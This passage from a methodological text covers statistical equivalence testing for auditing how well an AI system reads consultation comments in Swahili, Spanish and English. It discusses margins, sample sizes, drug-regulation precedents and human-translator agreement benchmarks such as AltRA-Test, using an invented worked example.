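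The auditor must also choose how often to accept a false pass. At the 5% level, a language whose true gap is exactly 5 points will pass one time in 20. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, uses the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, under which the same language would pass one time in 40. Spanish would still pass under that rule, with an upper end of 4.2.

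### Results that settle nothing

The system's Swahili is significantly worse than its English and has not passed, but the data do not show that it is unacceptably bad, because the true gap could be 2 points or 6.

Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, describe this mistake and a way to avoid it. Their procedure adds a test for whether the difference is larger than the margin, which requires the whole 95% interval to lie outside the margin. The 95% interval for Swahili runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points, which includes the margin of 5, so the verdict is "inconclusive".

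With 400 comments in each language and 20 errors in English, the verdicts on a second language would fall as follows:

- 28 errors or fewer: no worse than English by more than 5 points
- 29 to 56 errors: inconclusive
- 57 errors or more: worse than English by more than 5 points

The middle range is very wide. With a margin of 5 points, a language needs 28 or fewer errors to pass, because the rule has to allow for sampling error. People who read "5 points" as the largest gap an auditor will tolerate in the test results would wrongly expect a language with 40 errors (10%) to pass.

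An auditor facing an inconclusive result can refuse the language for now or collect more data. If the auditor collects more, each new look at the data is another chance for the system to pass by luck. This risk arises in Isager and Fitzgerald's illustration, where a company that gets an unclear result from a sales experiment continues until the result is clear. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that changing the sample size partway through a trial can substantially increase the rate of false conclusions. An auditor who might extend the test should say so beforehand and use a stricter significance level at each look.

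### How many comments a test needs

The required sample depends on the margin and on how good the system really is, which the auditor has to guess. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of passing (80% power), the number of comments in each language is roughly:

n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (margin − d)²

The error rates, the margin and the true gap d are fractions, so 5 percentage points is 0.05. The factor 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)², where 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from the 80% power.

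| True error rates | Margin | Separate comments, per language | Parallel comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 5 points | 235 | 100 |
| 5% and 5% | 2 points | 1,470 | 620 |
| 5% and 6% | 5 points | 400 | 195 |
| 5% and 9% | 5 points | 8,000 | 4,850 |

The required sample size depends on the distance between the true gap and the margin, and halving that distance quadruples the sample. If the system performs equally well in both languages, 235 comments are enough for a 5-point margin. If it is 4 points worse in Swahili, the distance is only 1 point and the test needs about 8,000 comments, eight times as many as the consultation received in Swahili. With 400 comments, a language with this gap would pass about one time in seven, even though the gap is within the margin.

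When the system performs equally well in both languages, a two-sided equivalence test needs about 325 comments for a 5-point margin and 2,035 for a 2-point margin, more than a one-sided test needs. When the true gap is 4 points, the two tests need practically the same number, because there is little doubt that the gap is within the margin in the opposite direction.

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* advises against assuming in the sample size calculation that the true gap is zero when there is good reason to expect a small difference, because the test is then likely to be inconclusive. People may be tempted to assume zero because it gives the smallest sample, but there is good reason to expect a small difference for most low-resource languages.

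### What a parallel test set saves

The last column of the table assumes that the auditor uses the same comments in both languages. Some comments are hard to read in any language, and with separate samples one language may get more of them by chance. Using the same comments in both removes this source of noise.

Only the comments that the system reads correctly in one language and wrongly in the other then contribute to the gap. If b is the share misread only in the second language and c the share misread only in English, the gap is b − c and its standard error is:

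SE = √[(b + c − (b − c)²)/n]

In the previous section's invented readings, the system misread 24 of the 400 comments only in Swahili, 8 only in English, and 12 in both. That gives a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 1.8 and lowers the upper end of the interval from 7.0 to 6.3. The result for Swahili is still inconclusive, and would be even if all 20 English errors recurred in Swahili, which would put the upper end at 5.6.

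How much pairing helps depends on how many errors the languages share. The table assumes that 60% of the English errors recur, as in the invented data, and in that case pairing cuts the sample sizes by 40% to 60%. If the languages shared no errors, pairing would save nothing. The smallest figure in the table is unreliable, because among 100 parallel comments the auditor should expect about 4 on which only one reading is wrong, which is too few for the formula. A careful auditor would use several times as many comments.

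The saving applies when an auditor compares two versions of the same comment. When the auditor averages across several languages, the same overlap has the opposite effect, because ten translations of one comment carry less information than ten different comments. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, ran equivalence tests across six of its languages and treated translations of the same English sentence as independent in its pooled results. It acknowledges this simplification, which probably makes the pooled results look more certain than they are.

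### Tests too blunt to find a difference

Careless work adds noise, which can hide a real difference between languages. This makes a significance test harder to pass, because the researcher hopes to find a difference, but it can make an equivalence test easier to pass. Drug regulators, who have long worried about this problem, call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. The FDA warns that when patients skip their pills or doctors measure the outcome badly, a worse drug can look as good as the old one.

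The easiest way to make a language audit less sensitive is to include easy comments. Suppose the auditor adds 400 comments such as "I support this" to each language, and the system reads them all correctly. The error rates fall to 2.5% in English and 4.5% in Swahili, the gap halves to 2 points, and the upper end of the interval drops to 3.5 points. Swahili now passes, although the system reads it no better than before. The new figures are accurate if half of the real comments are that simple. Otherwise, Swahili passes only because of the comments the auditor added.

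The scoring method can also be too coarse to detect a difference that readers notice. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, asked ten professional translators to score machine translations from English into Korean. Some documents came from a single translation system, and others were incoherent because they mixed sentences from several systems. On a scale of 100, the coherent documents averaged 86.1 and the mixed ones 86.9, well within a margin of 3 points. In a separate test, readers compared two versions of a passage and correctly identified the one by a single consistent translator in 87.3% of trials. The translators had given a mark for each sentence, and the scoring sheet had no place to record whether the sentences fit together.

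Labels of "for" and "against" have the same weakness. If the system drops the condition from "Fine, once they have repaired the road" more often in Swahili than in English, a test of those labels will mostly miss the difference.

The defence is to show that the test can fail a system. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared language models on 635 items with a 5-point margin. A set-up built on GPT-5.3 passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2, but the best set-up built on the older GPT-4.1 failed and would have needed a 12-point margin to pass. An auditor could run an old or deliberately damaged system through the same Swahili comments, and the test is worthless if that system also passes.

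### Where a margin comes from

The discussion so far takes the 5-point margin as given. In principle, the margin is the smallest difference that matters, but researchers seldom explain how they chose it. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, cite a review that found only 23 of 122 equivalence studies in psychology justified their margin.

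Some fields can set an equivalence margin by asking the people affected. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a study in which people filled in a mood questionnaire twice, several days apart, and said whether their mood had changed. The scores of those who reported a little change had shifted by slightly under 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so researchers can treat smaller shifts as too small to notice. This method relies on people noticing changes in their own mood, but people don't notice when a system misreads their comments, because nobody tells them. An auditor could show Swahili speakers how the system interpreted comments in Swahili and ask at what point the record stops being fair, but that would measure their opinion of other people's misreadings rather than whether they notice their own.

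Other researchers use costs to choose the smallest effect worth detecting. The same chapter describes an analysis of mental training for older drivers, which found that the training would pay for itself if it cut collisions by 25%. That figure could then serve as the threshold. The calculation needs a price for an accident. In a cost-benefit analysis of an audit, the cost of the human readers who could replace the system would be easy to look up, but misread comments have no accepted price.

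Recent studies of language models have used margins of 3, 5, 7 and 10 points but given few reasons for them. Choi and colleagues chose 10 because their puzzles come in three levels of difficulty, each defined to within 10 points of accuracy. That is sensible for a puzzle benchmark, but it concerns the benchmark's precision and does not show that a 10-point loss is unimportant to someone who writes in Korean. Swahili would pass under a 10-point margin in the invented consultation.

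*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gives a more substantial argument. It compared eight models that all scored near the top and chose a margin of 5 points because the next group of models was 30 to 48 points behind. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. Someone choosing between models can reasonably ignore differences that are small compared with that gap. But this argument makes the margin depend on the weaker models' scores, and if those were even lower, the same reasoning would permit a larger gap for Swahili.

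In practice, budgets often determine the margin. If both true error rates are 5%, a test with 400 comments in each language has 80% power for a margin of about 3.8 points. With 100 comments in each, the margin is about 7.7 points. An auditor could adopt whatever margin the sample can support, a practice the European Medicines Agency rejects for drugs. The agency says that if no feasible trial can exclude a relevant loss, the company should admit that rather than pick an achievable margin.

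The objection is stronger for languages. Low-resource languages have the fewest qualified readers, so they would get the smallest tests and therefore the loosest margins. Systems also tend to make the most mistakes in these languages.

Auditors could also base the margin on how often professional translators disagree with each other, or on how much error a vote total can contain without changing the result. Each basis needs a separate argument.

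### The precedent of drug regulation

Drug regulators have set equivalence margins for decades. In one well-known example, a company that sells a copy of an existing drug must show that the body absorbs it to nearly the same extent as the original. The whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' absorption must lie between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical for a ratio, since 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25.

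The rule is stricter than it sounds. A copy whose true absorption was 80% of the original's would almost never pass, for the same reason that Swahili could not pass with 40 errors. The rule also relies on knowledge from outside the test. Regulators know from trials of the original drug roughly how its effects change with the dose, and they narrow the limits for drugs where a small change is dangerous.

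When an effective treatment exists for a deadly disease, giving patients a placebo would be unethical, so a company testing a new drug compares it with the existing one. The FDA uses two margins for this comparison. The larger, M1, is the whole effect that the existing drug is known to have over a placebo, so a new drug that lost all of it would be no better than a placebo. The smaller, M2, is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept.

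The approval of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, shows the procedure:

1. Earlier trials had compared the existing drug, streptokinase, with a placebo. Taken together, they showed that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points.
2. To allow for uncertainty, the FDA used the lower end of the 95% interval, 2.1 points, as M1.
3. It decided that a new drug had to keep at least half of this benefit, which made M2 1.05 points.
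4. The new trial ruled out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points, and the FDA approved the drug.

Steps 1 and 2 come from data, but step 3 is a judgement. EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, commented on a draft of the guidance that the choice of M2 was subjective and probably often not well understood. It proposed that M1 should be enough to show that a drug works.

An auditor copying the procedure would run into trouble at step 1. The nearest thing to a placebo is a system that guesses. With two labels, it would be wrong half the time, so a system that misreads 5% of comments has an "effect" of 45 percentage points. Keeping half of that effect would allow an error rate of 27.5% in Swahili, which nobody would accept. The European Medicines Agency likewise says of drugs with large effects that keeping a fixed fraction of the benefit is not a clinical justification,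 and that the company must explain what losing the rest would mean for patients.

In medicine, someone can usually explain why a margin was chosen. The heart attack trials counted deaths, which are equally bad in every trial, but how much a misreading matters depends on how evenly commenters are divided. Five extra errors per hundred Swahili comments would not change the outcome if 70% of all commenters supported the proposal, but might if 51% did. So no single margin can suit all audits the way 80% to 125% suits generic drugs. The agency also asks companies to cite earlier trials in which experts judged a difference of a given size irrelevant, but few such judgments exist for audits of how systems read people's values.

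The two regulators differ on whether other advantages can justify a wider margin, a question that audits will also face. The FDA says that a larger loss of effectiveness may be justified if the new drug has a proven important advantage, such as greater safety. The European Medicines Agency does not accept assumed advantages as a reason to widen the margin when a company plans its trial, and prefers to weigh proven ones afterwards. An organisation may similarly argue for a wider margin because its AI system is fast and cheap, and because nobody would read the Swahili comments without it. The European approach seems safer here. In medicine, the patient who accepts a slightly weaker drug also gets the milder side effects, but with an AI reader, the organisation gets the savings and the people who wrote the comments bear the errors.

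### Margins chosen after the results

Anyone who has seen the Swahili interval can make Swahili pass by choosing a margin of 7.1 points. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, call this the pathological case. If the margin is always set just beyond the end of the interval, every test passes and the 5% limit on false passes no longer holds.

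They argue that a test is valid because its margin does not depend on the data, and that setting the margin beforehand is only one way to guarantee this. They describe a trial of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, that was designed to show that the drug was better than an alternative and failed. The company had not set a non-inferiority margin, so the FDA's reviewer applied the standard one for insulins, which had not been tailored to this trial. It was 0.4 percentage points on a measure of long-term blood sugar. The upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3, so the agency accepted that the drug was not inferior.

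A margin set in advance can still be a poor one. Two large trials of ximelagatran, a blood thinner, met their stated margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and other clots. The FDA's advisers later judged the margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly over possible liver damage.

Regulators have disagreed about whether a margin can be narrowed after a trial. A European paper from 2001 allowed it. If a trial planned with limits of 80% and 125% produced an interval from 90% to 115%, readers could use the tighter range, but nobody could widen the limits to make a failed trial pass. Campbell and Gustafson point out that allowing margins to be narrowed later would reward companies for first announcing the widest margin regulators would accept. The European Medicines Agency's stricter new draft says that conclusions should normally rest on the margin set in advance,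 and that a company planning to test several margins should say so beforehand.

The argument from independence is correct but helps little in language audits. The FDA could fall back on 0.4 because a standard existed, but an auditor who forgot to set a margin has no comparable standard. Announcing the margin before the test is therefore the only convincing evidence that the results did not influence it. Even that can fail when an organisation audits the same system every year. If Swahili scored 4 points below English last year, a margin of 8 points announced before this year's test would be formally independent of the new data, but it would still have been chosen so that Swahili passes.

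An equivalence margin chosen late can still be useful if the paper discloses the timing. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the main results were known. *PRISM* reports that all five comparisons fell within this margin, but also that nobody had set it in advance or shown independently that 7 points is negligible, so readers can discount the result accordingly.

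*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* also reports, beside its verdicts, the smallest margin at which each comparison would have passed. An audit could do this for every language. In the invented consultation, these margins are 3.7 points for Spanish and 7.0 for Swahili. A reader who would allow a margin of only 3 points, rather than 5, can see that Spanish would have failed too.

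## Disagreement among professional human translators as the benchmark

Qualified translators also misread comments and disagree about them, and an auditor could use how often they disagree as the margin. Two professionals can label "Fine, once they have repaired the road" differently without either making a mistake. If two translators often label the same Swahili comments differently, it seems unfair to fail a system that differs from them no more often than they differ from each other. Under this rule, a language would pass if the system does no worse in it than another qualified translator would.

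This benchmark is attractive because it bases the threshold on a measurement instead of someone's sense of what is tolerable. It also compares the system with a real alternative, because a government that rejects the system will probably hire a translator. Some versions need no reference labels, only several people who label the same comments independently.

Professional translators may disagree because a comment has two defensible readings, or because one of them was tired, badly briefed or unfamiliar with the dialect. Only the first kind of disagreement excuses a system that chooses the less common reading, and a plain rate of disagreement doesn't distinguish ambiguity from translator error.

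### How professionals score translations

Much of the evidence on disagreement between language professionals comes from people who rate translations. Their most detailed scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. The rater marks every stretch of text that contains an error, chooses a type from a list (mistranslation, omission, grammar, awkward style and so on) and grades the error as major or minor. A formula then turns the marks into a penalty, with weights that Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, call standard:

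penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors

Suppose a translator working from Swahili writes "Fine" and leaves out "once they have repaired the road". MQM counts this as one major omission and deducts 5 points. Another translator keeps the whole meaning but uses five clumsy phrases, and also loses 5 points. The two translations score the same, although only the first changes what the person wanted. An auditor who uses MQM should therefore count errors of meaning separately from errors of style, a distinction that Thellmann and colleagues make in their labels.

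A simpler scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA), drops the error types. Raters mark each faulty span as a major or minor error, then score the translation from 0 to 100 themselves.

Professionals agree less than one might hope under either scheme. Almaghout and colleagues at Apple compared human raters with each other and with four language models, using their own data on 70 language pairs and two public collections. By convention, researchers want a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The human raters fell below that level for nearly all language pairs and types of text. In the MQM ratings of English–German and Chinese–English translations, the stretches of text that two raters marked as errors overlapped with an F1 score (the combination of precision and recall described earlier for summaries) of only 0.51, even though one shared character counted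 as an overlap. The F1 score for agreement on which passages had no errors was 0.10.

These figures do not apply to a consultation. Raters had to find and judge errors in passages several paragraphs long, whereas labelling a short comment "for" or "against" leaves much less room to disagree. Almaghout and colleagues also doubt that 0.667 is a realistic minimum for such a subjective task. Their individual cases are more useful to an auditor than the figures, because they show how misleading a human benchmark can be.

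For English to Hindi and English to Thai, agreement between the two rounds of human ratings was close to zero or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggests a problem with one of them. Under a rule that allows a system to differ as much as people do, almost any system would have passed in those two languages.

English to Egyptian Arabic had the opposite pattern, with human agreement above 0.90. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. The raters had instructions to give zero to anything in the wrong variety, so they could agree without reading for subtle differences. All four language models had the same instructions but still gave these translations high scores, so here the comparison with people exposed a real failure.

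Gemini agreed with the human raters significantly better than they agreed with each other in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and subject area, and significantly worse in 20. Almaghout and colleagues, who had two human ratings of each text, warn against treating even those 8 as grounds for replacing people, because the human ratings were so unreliable. Thellmann and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's error marks matched the professional's with an average F1 of 0.55, but they had only one professional per language, so this score cannot be compared with agreement between professionals.

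### Claims that machines translate as well as people

Claims that machine translation has reached human level have a long history, and the early ones were mostly wrong. Many came from WMT, a yearly conference where research groups and companies submit translation systems and people rate the output. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined three language directions in which machines had seemed to match or outperform human translators in the 2019 results. It identified three faults in the ratings. Raters saw too little of the surrounding text, many of them were not skilled translators, and some compared the output with a reference translation instead of the original. A new evaluation that addressed these faults upheld only the claim of parity for English to German.

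In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators applied MQM to ten leading entries from WMT 2020, including human translations. They clearly preferred the human translations, while crowd workers had ranked the entries quite differently. The crowd workers had missed the errors that distinguished the machine translations from the human ones, just as insensitive equivalence tests miss real differences.

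Machine translation has since caught up with human translation, at least for languages with plenty of text. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports the rank of the human translation in each of WMT's MQM evaluations. In 2022 and 2023 it ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it ranked first in none of three. It came second for Japanese to Chinese and eighth for English to Spanish, and two human translations from English to German came sixth and ninth. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports better results for human translations in the same year, placing them in the winning group in 7 of 11 language pairs. Much of the difference arises because a translation can be in the winning group without having the highest score.

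Depending on the year and language pair, raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the segments translated by professionals. Many of these errors were stylistic, and the share that would turn a "for" into an "against" is probably far smaller. The errors still matter to an auditor who scores a system automatically against one professional's translation. When Kim, Park and Kim replaced the names in human translations with other names, even the two most robust scoring programs rated the same machine output higher against the corrupted translation than against the original in about a quarter of cases.

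Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recomputed the 2026 human ratings for 16 language pairs and found that human translations made from scratch were again in first place, among 44 entries. Post-edited translations, in which a person corrects machine output, placed eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document did. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic scoring system, built on a language model, that reversed this order, giving post-edited translations an average rank of 1.3 and translations from scratch 13.3.

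An auditor who promises that a system is "as good as a professional translator" therefore has to specify how the professional worked and who compared the two. Human and machine translation are also getting harder to keep separate. For its 2026 tests, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to post-edit machine output and planned no human translation for many language pairs. Kanojia and colleagues studied 16 pairs, 10 of which had no human translation.

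### Comparing the system with each person in turn

Two statistical tests turn the idea into a rule. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a language model may replace human labellers. It needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items, and it works like this:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, calculate how well that person's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the model's label does.
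2. Count the share of items on which the model matches them at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is larger than the person's share minus an allowance, ε (epsilon). If it is, the model wins against that person.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

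Suppose three translators label 100 Swahili comments, and the auditor compares how well the system and translator A each match the other two translators. They match equally well on 84 comments, A matches better on 10, and the system matches better on 6. The system therefore does at least as well as A on 90% of the comments, and A does at least as well as the system on 94%. The 4-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points. With ε at 0.10, the p-value is about 0.07 and the system does not win against A, but with ε at 0.15, the p-value is about 0.004 and the system wins.

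Human disagreement does not determine the test's margin, ε, so someone still has to choose it. Calderon and colleagues describe ε as a cost-benefit allowance for the greater expense and effort of human labelling. That makes sense for a researcher who both pays for the labels and is affected by their errors, but in a consultation the people who benefit from the savings are not the ones affected by the errors.

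When Calderon and colleagues tried the procedure on ten datasets with six models, all now old, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets.

### Replacing one label in a panel

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label every item, which is hard to arrange when each person can label only a few. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement. Their AltRA-Test compares panels of labels regardless of who gave them.

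The auditor draws a random sample of comments with replacement, so that some occur more than once, and takes three human labels for each. Krippendorff's alpha for these panels is Rₕ. The auditor then replaces one label in every panel with the system's and calculates alpha again, which gives Rₘ. The system may lower agreement by no more than the margin:

ε = c × (kᶜ / k) × (1 − Rₕ)

k is the number of labels in each panel, and kᶜ = 3 is the panel size for which Omar and colleagues calibrated c. The fraction shrinks the margin for larger panels, because replacing one label in ten changes agreement less than replacing one in three. They recommend c = 0.1, which makes the margin for panels of three 10% of the observed human disagreement, 1 − Rₕ. This allows agreement to fall by 0.02 if Rₕ is 0.8 and by 0.06 if Rₕ is 0.4.

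The auditor repeats the draw several hundred times and calculates Rₘ − Rₕ + ε each time. The system passes if the result is positive in at least 95% of the draws. This is a non-inferiority test, so a system that raises agreement passes easily.

Omar and colleagues chose 0.1 using simulations in which they knew the correct labels. At that value and with 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. They then ran the test on 18 models and 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step reasoning as the standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 35%. In 49 of the 71, the model's label raised agreement above the human level. The number of passes rose to 95 when each model used the best of up to five prompting methods, but an auditor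 should not rely on that figure, because trying several methods and keeping the best result gives a system extra chances to pass by luck.

Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on one dataset and none passed on four others, including one on which people agreed almost perfectly (0.90) and one on which they agreed little (0.31). A system's pass on restaurant reviews, for example, would therefore be poor evidence of how well it reads a consultation. Models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 100, so the tests need not be large.

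One dataset also had independent correct labels, which people matched 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt with at least that accuracy passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right. But the task was sorting photographs into ten categories, which is much easier than reading opinions.

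The margin grows with human disagreement, so a useless system can pass if people disagree enough. In the simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only if agreement is at least 0.2.

They also offer two variants for studies where differences between people matter. The group-wise variant runs the test separately for each group of labellers. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all labellers were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx labellers. An auditor could do the same with Swahili speakers from Mombasa and from Dar es Salaam, who may read the same phrase differently, although each group would need to supply at least three labels per comment.

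The equivalence variant also fails a system that raises agreement by more than the margin. For example, if professionals split evenly over conditional comments such as the one about the road, a system that always calls them support would make the labels look more consistent but hide the division among readers.

### The rule in the invented consultation

In the invented consultation, the simplest version of the rule compares the system's error rate with that of a single translator. Swahili passes because the system misreads 9% of comments and the translator misreads 10%. English fails with 5% for the system against 3% for the translator, and Spanish fails with 6% against 5%. Swahili is the only language to pass, even though the system makes the most mistakes in it. With 400 comments per language, these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but a larger test with the same percentages would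 give the same results.

AltRA-Test would be more lenient and follow the same pattern. If the comments are evenly split, and if people misread a share h of them and the system a share s, all independently, then agreement among people is:

Rₕ = (1 − 2h)²

In the mixed panel, one of the three pairs of labels comes from two people and two pairs involve the system, so:

Rₘ = [(1 − 2h)² + 2(1 − 2h)(1 − 2s)] / 3

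Setting Rₕ − Rₘ equal to the margin gives the highest error rate at which a system could pass in a very large test:

s = h + 0.3h(1 − h) / (1 − 2h)

| Language | Translator's error rate | Human agreement (Rₕ) | Highest passing error rate | System's error rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 0.88 | 3.9% | 5% | fails |
| Spanish | 5% | 0.81 | 6.6% | 6% | passes |
| Swahili | 10% | 0.64 | 13.4% | 9% | passes |

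In a test on only 400 comments, a system would need to stay clearly below these limits. The limit for Swahili is more than three times the limit for English. Where people make more mistakes, the system may match their higher error rate and also gets a wider margin.

By the same formula, the recommended minimum of 0.2 gives little protection in a consultation. On evenly split labels, agreement of 0.2 corresponds to translators who misread 28% of comments, and a system that misread 41% could pass, when guessing would get 50% wrong. Omar and colleagues set the minimum for tasks such as judging irony or persuasiveness, where people differ by taste. For judging whether someone supports a dam, a minimum nearer the conventional 0.667 seems right. The Swahili translators, at 0.64, would fall just short of 0.667.

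Whether it is a mistake to pass Swahili and fail English depends on what the auditor wants to know. The verdicts are sensible if the choice is between the system and one translator. Using the system for every language would misread 560 of the 10,000 comments, and using single translators would misread 410. Following the simple rule, with translators for English and Spanish and the system for Swahili, would misread 400, the fewest.

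However, the rule makes cross-lingual fidelity worse. When English speakers get a translator and Swahili speakers keep the system, the gap between the two languages grows from 4 points to 6.

The reference labels weaken the argument from ambiguity too. In most of the 40 cases where the translator departed from them, other Swahili speakers could presumably explain what the translator had missed. Those comments were clear enough, and the translator's 40 errors do not excuse the system's 36. An auditor can check this by having the translators reread and discuss the disputed comments. If they change their minds, the disagreement was due to error. If they still differ, the comment is probably ambiguous and should not count against the translators or the system.

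The government also doesn't have to use just one translator per comment. If three Swahili translators each misread 10% of comments independently and the majority decided, they would misread 2.8%. In practice their errors would overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but a system that beats one tired professional may still be far worse than a small panel. The benchmark therefore depends on how much the organisation is willing to spend on the human alternative.

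### Official translations in the European Parliament

Using human translation as the benchmark also assumes that professionals translate all languages about equally well. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, came across evidence that may count against this assumption while studying whose speeches a language model keeps when it summarises a debate.

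The researchers took 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, a period for which official English translations exist. Five models summarised each debate twice, once from the speeches in their original languages and once from the official English text. The models were GPT-5, two versions of Claude and two small open models. Newer models have since overtaken all five. Another model, Qwen3, then extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers compared this with the speech as originally delivered. Three people checked a sample of the extractions and judged 96% accurate.

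Speakers of languages with less text online fared worse, as Cunningham and colleagues had expected. The penalty remained when the models worked from the official translations, although the researchers had expected it to disappear because the models then read only English. Language had a smaller effect than speaking in the middle of a debate. For the two small models, it had no detectable effect in mid-debate speeches, which those models mostly ignored in any language.

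If professional translators had already lost part of what these speakers said, matching a professional would be a lower standard in Estonian than in French. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that relay translation could cause this loss. For some language combinations, the Parliament has one translator put the speech into a widely used language and another translate that version. Each step can lose something, and a summariser given only the final text cannot recover it. This explanation is less convincing for translations into English, because English is one of the usual relay languages and a speech translated into it may not need the extra step.

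The measurement is at least as likely to explain the low scores. Cunningham and colleagues used BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal representations of words to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning. They compared extracts from the English summaries with the original speeches, so the program had to match English with Estonian or Maltese. A program that handles those languages badly will give a low score even to a perfectly faithful summary, whether the summariser worked from the original or the translation. They found low scores in both cases, and they acknowledge that multilingual models of this type are weak in such languages.

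BERTScore doesn't reliably capture meaning, even in English. The researchers tested their speaker-by-speaker method on a toy debate they had written about spending on doughnuts. A faithful summary scored 0.77, but a legitimate paraphrase scored 0.56, barely above the 0.50 for a summary that swapped two speakers' opposing positions.

Comparing each official translation directly with the original speech would help separate the explanations. If those scores are already lower for Estonian than for French, the summariser is not the cause, and bilingual readers could check a few dozen of the translations to see whether the translators or the program had failed. Some of the gap could also come from what the speakers said, because different people gave the speeches on different subjects and there were few speeches in the smallest languages.

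An auditor can conclude from the study only that giving the system a professional translation does not guarantee equal treatment, and that nobody can assume the human baseline is equally good in every language without measuring it. The study does not establish that the Parliament's translators served some members worse than others.

### Errors that people and systems share

A test based on agreement cannot detect a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose Swahili speakers often decline politely, and both the translators and the system read these refusals as mild support. Their labels would match, so alpha would be high and the system would pass, even though the consultation would overstate support among Swahili speakers. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When they simulated a bias shared by people and model, their test still rejected models that were less accurate than the people, but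 it cannot detect that the people are wrong.

Professional translators and AI systems are quite likely to share errors, because language models learn partly from texts that professionals have translated, and professionals increasingly start from machine output. If the benchmark translators post-edited a draft from a model similar to the one under test, some of their agreement with the system comes from the draft. An auditor should at least require them to read the comments without machine help.

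Kanojia and colleagues found an extreme case of machine translation systems making the same mistake. They built reference translations by using automatic quality scores to choose the best of many machine versions, but 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents appeared to be in the wrong language, such as fluent Russian where the task called for Kazakh. (Nine of these were false alarms in Indonesian.) Choosing the version that agreed best with other leading candidates still left 87 such documents, because this method can favor a mistake that several systems share. A separate program that only identified the language caught the problem.

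Reference labels from people close to the commenters are worth keeping even when a test does not require them, because they can expose errors that translators and systems share. They also show the direction of errors, which matters because a single system applies the same tendencies to all 1,000 Swahili comments, while the mistakes of ten translators with different habits will partly offset one another.

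### Languages with few professionals

The tests need at least three people per language, and an auditor will struggle to find them for many languages. The company that recruited raters for Almaghout and colleagues hired linguists for rare language pairs when it could not find professional graders. The linguists may have done the work just as well, but a benchmark called "professional disagreement" then measures disagreement among professional graders in some languages and among linguists in others.

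When the benchmark relies on only a few translators, one bad translator can lower it substantially. If three Swahili translators misread 5%, 5% and 20% of the comments, their average is 10%, and a system that misreads 9% appears to beat them even though it makes nearly twice as many mistakes as two of the three. Comparing the system with each translator separately, as the Alternative Annotator Test does, would reveal this if ε, the margin the test allows the system, is small. The organisation that wants to use the system often also chooses and pays the translators, so it can lower its own standard by hiring cheaply or briefing them badly.

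An auditor can guard against this by first scoring the translators against reference labels and replacing any who do much worse than their colleagues. But other qualified speakers should set those labels. Where only three qualified speakers are available, they may have to both set the labels and be scored against them. Their measured error rate would then be too low, which would hold the system to a stricter standard than any translator had met.

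## Error rates relative to English

When the benchmark was professional translators, Swahili passed with 9% errors and English failed with 5%, because the auditor used different translators for each language. Anyone who finds that unfair to Swahili speakers probably wants one standard for every language. That standard is usually English, so a language passes if the system reads it nearly as well as it reads English.

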